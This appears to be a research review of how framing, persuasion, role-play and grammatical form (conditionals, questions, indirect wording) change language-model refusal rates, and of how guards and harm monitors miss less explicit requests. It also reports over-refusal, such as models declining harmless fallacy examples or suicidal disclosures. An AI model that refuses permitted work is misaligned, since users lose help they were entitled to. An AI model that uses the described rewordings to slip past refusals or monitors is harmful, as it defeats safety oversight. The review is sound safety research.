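In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) measured how much framing matters when the content is harmless. Kanke asked models to dodge a claim with a rhetorical fallacy: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), an ad hominem attack (attacking the speaker) or a red herring (changing the subject). The 80 claims range from "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" to contested political opinions. Kanke combined them with 15 prompts in seven framings and ran each combination five times on four models, producing 23,990 usable replies. Two judge models scored the replies without being shown which model or prompt had produced them.

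The table gives refusal rates for the two models that refused often. It omits DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, which refused at most 1.1% of requests in any framing.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Same request, for a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Same request, with a stated wish to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Same request, with the model as a debate coach | 0.6% | 0.0% |
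| Model chooses one of three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Request to dodge the claim, no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| Same request, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The debate coach framing, which asks for examples to help students recognize manipulation, nearly eliminated refusal. The change was largest for ad hominem attacks. Claude refused 96.5% of plain requests for them and GPT-5.5 refused 89.5%, but neither model refused any under the coach framing. Claude was especially inconsistent when it could choose the fallacy, because it almost never refused and most often chose the ad hominem attack.

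The coach's answers give much the same help outside the frame. At least 89% of each model's coach replies named the fallacy alongside the example. The label is useful to a student, but anyone can delete it and keep the attack. That isn't a reason to refuse the coach, because a made-up remark about a fictional opponent's knowledge of football is hardly dangerous. The models' more obvious mistake was refusing so many of the plain requests.

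The claim itself mattered much less. Averaged over models and prompts, refusal rates ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims. But every claim was suitable for an ordinary debate, so there was little reason for refusal to vary. The result doesn't show that a teaching frame would matter more than the claim if some claims were dangerous.

Kanke's framings also change the model's role, the format of the answer and the stated purpose at the same time, so the fall under the coach framing can't be attributed to the role alone. No human checked the judges' labels. The two judges agreed on 98.9% of refusal labels, but they followed a rule that counted any explicit "I can't" as a refusal, so replies that went on to help could be counted as refusals.

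### Role-play and persuasion in SORRY-Bench

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence on requests that a model has better reason to refuse. For *SORRY-Bench*, they collected 440 potentially unsafe commands, ten in each of 44 categories, and rewrote each in 20 ways. One rewrite used role-play, and five used persuasion techniques, such as a logical argument for helping or a false account of the user or the situation.

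The researchers trained a small model on human labels and used it to classify each reply. A reply counted as compliance if it contained substantial help with the unsafe request, even if it began with a warning or an apology. The table compares some of these results with newer ones from Barmina and colleagues, who used the same classifier but dropped 37 requests that overlapped with their training data.

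| Model | Plain command | Role-play | Logical argument | False account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 35% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama-3 70B | 35% | 43% | 78% | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 18% | 85% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 97% | 80% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 17% | 16% | 59% | 49% |

Role-play made little difference to most of these models. The exceptions in the 2024 test were Mistral 7B and two other small models, whose compliance rose by 19 to 30 percentage points. Persuasion was much more effective, and the five techniques produced compliance rates of 31% to 59% on Qwen3.5-27B.

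A persuasive argument, unlike a story, gives the model a reason to help. It may also change the request. Someone who argues that a shop needs to understand shoplifting to prevent it can reasonably expect advice on prevention rather than on how to shoplift. When labelling replies to persuasive prompts, Xie and colleagues noticed that some contained bullet points that looked like help but didn't answer the request. They counted those replies as refusals, but a judge model will miss some of them, so part of the measured rise in compliance may not be real.

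The role-play result is also narrow, because SORRY-Bench contains only one role-play rewrite per request, sent as a single message. It doesn't test what happens when a user develops a character over a long conversation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means it no longer separates the best models. Barmina and colleagues' figures suggest that the persuasion rewrites can still reveal large differences between prompts, at least on open models.

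### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Someone who tells a chat assistant about having suicidal thoughts may hope for a kind reply, but hasn't asked for any help that the model should withhold. If the model replies "I can't help with that", it treats their statement as a request to be refused and leaves them without an answer.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models about 3,200 social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage, offered only generic text, or referred the person elsewhere instead of giving a real response. Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1 8B refused 9.5% to 19%. GPT-4o mini refused 3% to 7%, and most of the others almost never refused.

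The researchers also checked each reply against a list of 29 problems, such as ignoring distress or giving inaccurate information. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts had at least one problem, so a low refusal rate didn't guarantee a good response.

Telling the model what kind of disclosure it was reading reduced refusal but didn't reliably improve the replies. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. It had instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking the person's immediate safety and connecting them with support. With both the protocol and the description of the disclosure, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a problem, depending on the model.

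Goel and colleagues found evidence that models refuse suicide-related disclosures partly through the same internal mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none about suicide, to identify a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two, then removed that pattern while the model read posts containing disclosures. On a set chosen to include many refused posts, Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 34.0% to 0.3%. But the share of replies with a problem rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, so a model that stops refusing still needs to learn how to respond.

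The posts were written for other people on social media, and a real user might address a chatbot differently. A language model scored the replies, and its scores can't show whether a person in distress would have felt supported. When a message combines a disclosure with a request for dangerous instructions, Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can firmly decline to give the instructions and still respond to the person's distress.

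### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version barred models from producing restricted content, such as hazardous information, but let them transform restricted content that the user had supplied. Sexual content involving minors was an exception that models were not allowed to transform either. Sensitive content, such as gore, was allowed in suitable contexts.

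The rule on transformations makes sense when the user already has the information. It fits less well when a user asks for a translation of hazardous text they can't read, because the translation gives them information they didn't have. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, and Jordan cites a version from August 2026.

In *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith apply honesty norms only to sincere assertions. A Claude model is therefore not lying when it argues one side of a debate or plays a role the user has set up, much as Searle's novelist isn't. They treat harm separately, asking the model to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone will misuse the information. They also suggest that the model imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would work best across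 that group.

### Whether a frame should count as evidence

The strictest policy would treat every frame as neutral and decide only on what the answer contains. Its main attraction is that frames cost nothing to add, and a model usually can't check whether a user is really a novelist or a teacher. The value of a frame as evidence about the user's aim depends on who uses it:

odds of a harmful aim with the frame = odds without it × P(frame | harmful aim) / P(frame | harmless aim).

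Suppose one user has a harmful aim for every 1,000 who don't, and 20% of harmless users ask for a story but only 2% of harmful users do. Among users who ask for a story, there is then one harmful user for every 10,000 harmless ones. If a model then answers requests for stories more freely, harmful users have a reason to make them. Once 20% of harmful users ask for a story, the request is no longer evidence that a user is harmless, and if 60% do, someone who asks for a story is more likely to have a harmful aim than the average user.

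Frames that make a user look worse are more credible, because few people would invent a bad motive. GPT-5.5 therefore had fairly credible evidence when it refused people who said they wanted to manipulate an opponent. But users can learn from these refusals to leave the motive out, and a plain request then gets them the same text about two-thirds of the time. The campaign framing is weaker evidence of a bad motive, since most people who work on campaigns have ordinary reasons to answer a rival's claim.

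A model that ignored how a request is framed would mishandle quotations, because classifying a threat is different from making one. It would also miss what the framing indicates about the answer the user needs. For example, a novelist can usually do without exact quantities, and a student of rhetoric wants the fallacy labelled. The model can use the framing to decide how much detail to include without treating it as proof of who is asking. If only the full dangerous method would satisfy the request, the story around it is a poor reason to provide it.

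## Why refusal depends on form

When a model refuses a harmful command but answers the same request phrased as a conditional, it may have failed to detect the harm in the conditional. Or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway, because its refusals depend partly on the request having a familiar form. The model could have learned either fault from its training examples. Researchers have tested these explanations by measuring activity inside models and counting the forms in their training data.

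### Looking for harm inside the model

A language model processes a request in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Requests that the model treats alike tend to have similar hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to find out what information those states contain.

Klerings and colleagues used centroid probes, which compare a request with two averages. They took 70% of the commands in their test set, both harmful ones and harmless lookalikes, and averaged the hidden states of each group in every layer. Call these averages μ_harmful and μ_benign. A new request with hidden state h then gets the score

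s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_benign).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The researchers averaged the score over all layers and classified a request as harmful if the average was zero or more.

They then tested the probes on the remaining 30% of requests in all eight forms. Accuracy was about 70% on commands and close to that on the other seven forms, even though attack success rates varied widely. They concluded that the models represent harm equally well regardless of grammatical form, so the failures must be caused by something other than not recognizing harm.

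The probes support that conclusion only weakly. Guessing would score 50%, and a probe that scores 70% misclassifies about 18 of the 60 test requests in each form. Gemma-2 2B answered 24% of harmful conditionals, which would be about seven of the 30 in the test set. The probe could have misclassified all seven and still scored 70%.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the scores change. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 21 of 30 harmful commands and 21 of 30 harmless ones. If the conditional form lowers every score a little, the probe might correctly classify only 16 of the harmful requests but 26 of the harmless ones. Accuracy would be 70% both times, even though the harm signal had weakened. Such a shift is plausible because Gemma-2 2B answered more conditionals than commands, for both harmful and harmless requests.

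### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that a model can detect harm without refusing. They introduced the probing method that Klerings and colleagues used. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes the markers that tell a chat model to reply. The hidden states at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second by whether the model refused.

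The refusal signal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a request's refusal signal is the amount of activity along it. Changing that activity while a chat model runs, which researchers call steering, could make it refuse harmless instructions or stop refusing harmful ones.

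Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harm that is separate from the refusal direction, and tried to show that the two have different effects. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Strengthening the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment. The refusal result is harder to interpret, because steering towards refusal also makes the model more likely to say "No".

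Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to requests that lack necessary information. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals.

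### Strengthening an "imperative" feature

A hidden state mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can name, such as commands or the names of cities. Language models write the feature labels, so the labels are approximate.

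Klerings and colleagues searched the early layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that would raise the refusal signal and were more active in commands than in conditionals. One was labeled as representing imperative verbs and commands. The model had answered 97 harmful requests phrased in the seven forms other than commands, but it refused all 97 when the researchers strengthened this feature. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned only about 18% of the answers into refusals.

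The wording of the requests did not change, so this is strong evidence that something other than their content affects refusal. It is weaker evidence that grammatical mood is the cause, because the search picked features for their expected effect on refusal, and the table shows that several others worked almost as well. The table also includes features that the researchers found in two larger models.

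| Model | Feature label, shortened | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Answered harmless lookalikes that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Imperative verbs and commands | 100% | 55% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Phrases that begin with "how to" | 96% | 31% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Phrases or questions starting with "how to" | 91% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Instructions | 97% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Getting guidance or instructions | 98% | 44% |

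"How to" appears in questions and statements as well as commands, so these features may represent a request for instructions rather than the imperative mood. Commands often express such requests most plainly.

The right-hand column shows that, with the "imperative" feature strengthened, Gemma-2 2B refused 49% to 66% of the harmless lookalikes it had previously answered, depending on their form. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that anything that pushes a model towards refusal normally has this side effect.

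Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate" that needs both harm and imperative form. But Gemma-2 2B refused most harmful requests in every other form too, so it doesn't need a command. Weakening the feature in harmful commands also produced a harmful answer in only 8 of 100 cases. The results fit addition better than an AND-gate. Suppose the model refuses when

H + F > t,

where H is the strength of the harm signal, F is what the form contributes and t is a threshold. With t = 10, F = 4 for commands and F = 1 for conditionals, a request with H = 7 gets a refusal as a command and an answer as a conditional. A request with H = 9.5 gets a refusal in both forms. An everyday request with H = 1 gets an answer in both, which matches the finding that models almost never refuse everyday commands.

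### A format that competes with refusal

A familiar form may also start the model on a different kind of reply before a refusal can develop. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions that the model had to answer with a letter. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they often refused the same questions in open form.

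They also estimated the most likely next word at each layer of the model. With open questions, the likelihood of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction settled on an answer letter between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal developed. At layer 11, the open versions of questions the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The same comparison in Qwen3-8B was too noisy to confirm the effect.

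To test whether choosing an answer letter blocks refusal, the researchers disabled the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to that choice. The probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, so choosing a letter explains some of the drop in refusals, but perhaps not much of it. Picking a letter is also a different task from writing an explanation, and a model may have learned to treat exam questions differently for reasons unrelated to grammar.

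### When the harm signal falls with the wording

The probe results suggest that harm detection still works when a request's grammar changes. But in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne found that harm detection weakens as requests become less explicit. Karne built a harm direction for Gemma-4-31B from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then measured all 647 test requests along it at each level of explicitness. Scores are in standard deviations among 10,000 ordinary chatbot messages, 1% of which score above 2.1.

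| Version | Harm signal, refused requests | Harm signal, answered requests | Refusal signal, refused requests | Refusal signal, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 3.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Direct | 3.9 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Blunt | 4.9 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 2.9 |

The harm signal averaged 4.8 for blunt versions of the requests, 3.6 for direct versions and 2.1 for indirect ones. It was also much lower for requests the model answered than for those it refused at the same level of directness. For the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the harm signal fell by 3.8 units and the refusal signal by 5.7. Because both signals fell together, these measurements can't show whether the weaker harm signal caused the weaker refusal signal.

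Karne tested whether an explicitness direction in the hidden states of Qwen3Guard, one of the guards from the main experiment, affects how many requests it flags. This direction is the average change in hidden states from the indirect to the blunt versions of requests. Karne calculated it from half of the requests, then used it to steer the guard on indirect requests from the other half that Gemma-4-31B had answered, without changing their text. The table shows how many of these requests the guard flagged.

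| Direction added | No change | Half of the average indirect-to-blunt change | The full average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness with its harm component removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness learned from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The most revealing direction is the difference between blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, such as a request for a cake recipe. Neither version is dangerous, yet adding this direction made the guard flag nearly everything, so the guard treats bluntness as evidence of harm. Karne cautions that the result comes from one guard and that removing a single harm direction may leave harm information elsewhere in the hidden state.

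The same direction also raised the guard's harm signal by 3.8 units at full strength, so a measurement labelled "harm" can rise when only bluntness has changed. This complicates the results for Gemma-4-31B, whose harm signal may have fallen partly because it also measures explicitness. If so, the model might have kept some knowledge of the harm in a form that this measurement misses.

### Why the two results are compatible

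Klerings and colleagues mostly changed the grammar of requests, while Karne changed how openly the requests stated their aims. A model could plausibly detect the aim equally well in every tense but less well when a request only hints at it.

The two studies also differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Both compare hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, but one reports how often the score falls on the correct side of zero, and the other reports the score itself. A score can therefore drop substantially, from 5 to 2 for example, without changing the first study's result.

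Karne's figures also show that the harm signal can weaken considerably when requests become indirect and still separate most harmful requests from ordinary ones. A monitor built from this signal scored an indirect harmful request higher than an ordinary message 83% of the time, compared with 98% for blunt versions. The probes in *Mood Matters* had the harder task of separating harmful requests from harmless lookalikes, which may be why their accuracy was only 70%.

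*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B during successful jailbreaks and found both kinds of failure. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal instead, and the model answered even though the refusal signal stayed high. A high refusal signal before the reply starts therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal. With both types of attack, the harm signal was strong while the model wrote its answer, so even a model that misses the harm in a request may detect it in the reply.

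The most likely explanation is that form affects refusal in two ways. Some changes of grammar lower the form's contribution to refusal with little effect on the harm signal, while less explicit wording lowers both. A stronger test would measure both signals in one model for every combination of grammar and explicitness, and report them separately for answered and refused requests. Klerings and colleagues report a single probe accuracy across harmful and harmless requests, so the harm signal in the conditionals that their models answered is unknown.

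### What the training data contain

Klerings and colleagues also counted the forms of prompts in the training data for three families of open models. They classified the final sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question and as active or passive.

| Model family | First stage (supervised fine-tuning) | Second stage (preference training) | Third stage (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
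| Olmo-3 | 87% commands | 81% commands | 84% commands |
| Apertus | 59% commands | 81% commands | None listed |
| Tulu-3 | 73% commands | 82% commands | 60% commands |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were active. Real users' prompts contain a much smaller share of commands. The gap between forms was already present in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others.

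These totals include both harmful and harmless prompts. In the training data for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples contain a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, but the models still refuse commands most reliably. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the many commands elsewhere in the data outweigh the balanced safety examples.

The problem with that suggestion is that most commands in the training data are harmless, and the model learns to obey them. About one in ten of Tulu-3's supervised examples concerns safety. Suppose that half of these are commands, half are questions, and all call for a refusal. Out of 1,000 training prompts, the model should then refuse 50 of the 730 commands (7%) and 50 of the 270 questions (19%). A model that used grammatical mood as a shortcut would therefore refuse questions more readily than commands, but in practice models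 refuse commands more readily.

A shortage of refusal examples in particular forms better explains some of the results. The audit didn't count conditionals or nominalized requests, the two forms in which Gemma-2 2B gave the most harmful answers. If the safety data contain few of either, balancing commands and questions would do little to make models refuse them. But rarity can't explain everything, since requests phrased as statements are probably uncommon too, and models reliably refuse harmful ones. Klerings and colleagues think refusal training on commands may carry over to statements because both state the aim openly, which would fit Karne's results on explicitness.

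Apertus 8B had the widest gap between commands and conditionals, and Tulu-3 70B had the narrowest. This would be expected if a more balanced set of safety examples helps, but three model families are too few to rule out other differences between them. In Klerings and colleagues' retraining experiment, safety examples in mixed forms removed most of the gap, which is much better evidence that the data matter.

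### Behaviour that attaches to a format

Other fine-tuning studies show that a model can learn a behaviour in one format and fail to apply it in another. Most of them examine compliance. Developers often fine-tune a chat model on a harmless task, and the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, especially those written in the format of the new training data.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, demonstrated this with prompt templates, the fixed text that a service places around each user's message. They trained copies of Llama 2-Chat 7B on school mathematics problems, each with one of five templates, and then tested them on 400 harmful commands. Meta, the model's developer, recommended one of the templates, which includes a safety instruction. When tested with Meta's template, the original model had an attack success rate of 0%. The rate was 18%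 after training with that same template, but at most about 1% after training with any of the other four.

The harmful commands were identical in every test, so neither their grammar nor their aim can explain the difference. The mathematics training apparently taught the model to comply when a prompt used a particular template. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune models without the safety instruction and add it when the model is in use.

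Templates can also be patterns of grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. One model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning. In a controlled test, they fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models on facts in which each subject area had its own pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in their subject area's usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% in another subject area's pattern.

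Shaib and colleagues then added phrases with patterns from other training data to 1,000 harmful requests and measured how often OLMo-2 7B refused. Phrases from data on step-by-step reasoning lowered the refusal rate in nine of ten comparisons, once from 40% to 2.5%. Phrases from mathematics data raised it in eight of ten, once to 78.5%. These opposite effects are hard to explain if a model complies whenever it recognizes a pattern from harmless data. The experiment is better evidence that patterns affect refusal than that they make a model dangerous, because the added phrases also gave the model new tasks and a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

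Requests for a particular style of answer have a similar effect. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed words that specified only the style from 2,134 harmful requests. The same edit would shorten "create a list of healthy snacks" to "healthy snacks". In 32 of 36 models, attacks succeeded more often with the style words than without them. For OLMo models, whose training data are public, the style words in successful requests overlapped more with that data than the style words in unsuccessful requests did.

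This comparison seems to conflict with *Mood Matters*, in which Gemma-2 2B gave more harmful answers to nominalized requests than to commands, because removing the style words often turns a command into a bare noun phrase. But the nominalized requests still named a task, as in "The procedure for the descaling of a kettle." A phrase such as "healthy snacks" doesn't make clear what the user wants, so a model may reply with a definition or a question, which would count as a failed attack even if the model had not refused.

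Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by changing the training data. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists, poems or no particular style, and tested each copy on harmful requests in all these styles. The attack success rate rose sharply when the harmful requests matched the style of the training data. It mattered little whether the style words came at the beginning or the end of the request, so the copies had learned more than a fixed opening phrase. Mixing in more instructions without style words reduced the effect.

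## Building a training set that covers the forms

Xiao and colleagues made a model less dependent on one style by mixing other instructions into its training data. Developers can do something similar for the grammatical forms of harmful requests. They first count the forms in their existing examples and decide which to add. They then write harmful and harmless requests in those forms, decide what share of the examples should be refusals, set some requests and forms aside for testing, and retrain the model. Finally, they test it again in every form, because carelessly added examples can replace one shortcut (a surface feature the model uses instead of the intended reason) with another.

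### Counting forms under each label

Klerings and colleagues used software to count commands and questions in their audit, and checked it on 200 prompts of known form. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.999 for mood and 0.92 for the passive voice. Those prompts were tidy rewrites from the researchers' own test, while real prompts include fragments and pasted documents, so a developer should also check a sample by hand.

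The count should separate requests that the model should refuse from those it should answer. Form carries no information about the label when

P(refuse | form) = P(refuse)

for every form, meaning that refusals make up the same share of commands, questions, conditionals and so on.

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a count of this kind for VLGuard, a dataset for training models that read images as well as text. More than 80% of the safe queries opened with "what", while "share" appeared only in unsafe ones. A model trained on this data gave almost no harmful answers to the unsafe queries as written. When the researchers reworded those queries to open with "what", the attack success rate (ASR) was 29% on one try and approached 90% with repeated tries. Rewordings without "what" still failed. The model also often refused harmless queries when they opened with "share",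 so the skewed data led to both harmful answers and over-refusal.

Guards that check a model's replies can learn a similar shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports an audit of WildGuardMix, a training set for guards. The set has 21,286 replies to harmful requests, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". The labels may all be correct, but a guard can fit them by looking for refusal phrases. It might then pass a reply that apologizes but still gives the harmful instructions.

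The explicitness of requests needs to be counted separately. Of the 647 harmful requests that Karne took from public benchmarks for *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, 335 were blunt in their original wording, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. A training set with the same mix would have about one indirect request in 46.

### Choosing which combinations to write

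Suppose a developer wants to cover 10 topics, 8 grammatical forms, 3 levels of explicitness and 4 frames. That makes 10 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 960 combinations, so the developer would need 1,920 requests to have one harmful and one harmless request for each. People would have to check them all, and some combinations would be hard to express in a natural sentence.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two settings caused most of the failures in NIST's studies, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Testers therefore often cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. In the training set, each form would appear at least once with each topic, each level and each frame, and the other pairs would be covered in the same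 way.

Covering every pair takes at least 80 cells, because there are 80 pairs of topic and form and each cell contains only one of them. The mathematician Colbourn gives the general lower bound, which for pairs is the product of the two largest numbers of values. In this example, 80 cells are also enough. Number the topics t from 0 to 9 and the forms f from 0 to 7, and give each pair of topic and form

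level = (t + f) mod 3

frame = (t + f) mod 4,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Each topic then appears with eight consecutive values of t + f, which is enough to include every level and every frame. Each form appears with ten consecutive values, so it meets them all too. The sum t + f takes every value from 0 to 16, and the values from 0 to 11 alone produce all 12 pairs of level and frame.

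If the developer writes a harmful and a harmless request for each of the 80 cells, the set has 160 requests and every pair appears under both labels. Treating the label as a fifth factor within the original 80 cells would halve the number of requests, but some pairs might then appear under only one label. For example, conditionals would appear under both labels, but conditionals set in a story might always be harmful.

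Pairwise coverage misses many combinations of three values. The 80 cells contain 320 of the 776 possible triples, or 41%. For example, they leave out 16 of the 96 combinations of form, level and frame. If a model fails only on past-tense questions that are indirect and set in a story, the training set may include no such questions. Covering every triple would take at least 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 cells.

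Coverage also measures only whether a combination appears, so one conditional counts as much as a thousand, although a model may need many examples to learn from. The developer still has to choose the right factors, since a set that covers every pair on this list could be entirely in English.

Some evidence suggests that missing pairs matter in machine learning as well as in software testing. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, one of which was the label (the digit). For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49% of images whose pairs of values had all appeared in training, and on 18% of images with at least one pair that had not.

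They measured the gap between the two datasets as

|T \ S| / |T|,

where T is the set of value combinations in the test data, S is the set in the training data, and T \ S contains those found only in the test data. The result is 0 if the training data include every combination in the test and 1 if they include none. For example, if a developer trains only on commands in four frames and tests eight forms in the same four frames, 28 of the 32 pairs are missing from training and the result is 0.875.

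When Cody and colleagues left out the one factor that depended strongly on rotation in their handwriting study, coverage no longer correlated with accuracy. Handwriting is very different from refusal, but a developer can similarly cover every combination of tense and voice and learn little if the model's refusals depend on how explicit the request is.

### Retraining with mixed forms

Klerings and colleagues tested whether more varied safety data would remove the gap between forms. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no prior chat training, on a tenth of the first-stage training data for Tulu-3. They cut the share of safety examples from 10% to 1% to limit over-refusal. One copy had no safety examples, another had only commands, and a third had rewrites in mixed forms. The table gives the ASR@10 of each copy.

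| Form tested | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Refusal training on commands alone did little to stop the model from complying with harmful requests phrased as conditionals, while training on a mix of forms cut the compliance rate for conditionals to 8%. The model trained on the mix scored about as well as the commands-only model on general knowledge and instruction following, and slightly better on mathematics. Both started from the same base model and shared most of their other training data, so the difference in compliance is strong evidence that the refusal training data contribute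 to the gap between commands and conditionals.

However, responses to harmful commands became less safe, with the unsafe rate rising from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the mixed set had too few refusals of commands to offset the ordinary commands that the model learned to obey. For example, suppose a set of 10,000 examples includes 100 safety examples. If 73% of the rest are commands, as in Tulu-3's data, the set has about 7,200 ordinary commands. If all 100 safety examples are commands, there is one refusal for every 72 ordinary commands. If the safety examples are spread evenly over eight forms, only 12 or 13 are commands, which is about one refusal for every 580 ordinary commands.

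A shortage of refusals can't fully explain the difference, since an even mix would have the same number for every form. The difference probably comes from the ordinary data, where commands are common but conditionals and noun phrases are likely rare. The model therefore gets little practice answering conditionals, so a few refusals can have a large effect.

The researchers rewrote only the safety examples, so most conditionals in the training data may have called for a refusal. The mixed copy could have learned to refuse conditionals in general, which would explain both the low ASR for conditionals and why commands ended up with the highest. The researchers don't report refusal rates for harmless requests alongside these results, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from recognizing harm.

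The simplest remedy for dilution is to add the new forms without removing any commands. The example above would keep its 100 harmful commands and gain 700 versions in other forms. Safety examples would then make up about 7.5% of the set, and bringing them back to 1% would take roughly 79,000 ordinary examples in all. Some mixtures don't need this remedy. Bianchi and colleagues' half-and-half mix of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone.

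### Putting every form under both labels

Karne directly tested what happens when harmless examples lack a form, though with a guard instead of a chat model. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard using 450 of the 647 harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Each training set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. After training, Karne reset the guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot messages.

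The first column covers 105 test requests that Gemma-4-31B had answered when they were phrased indirectly. The next two columns show false alarms on ordinary messages rewritten indirectly and on XSTest's safe prompts. The last column shows the average share of harmful requests flagged on 24 unseen benchmarks. OR-Bench is a public set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Training data | Harmful indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests | XSTest safe prompts | Unseen benchmarks |
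|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals and ordinary messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful rewrites and ordinary messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful originals and ordinary messages, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |

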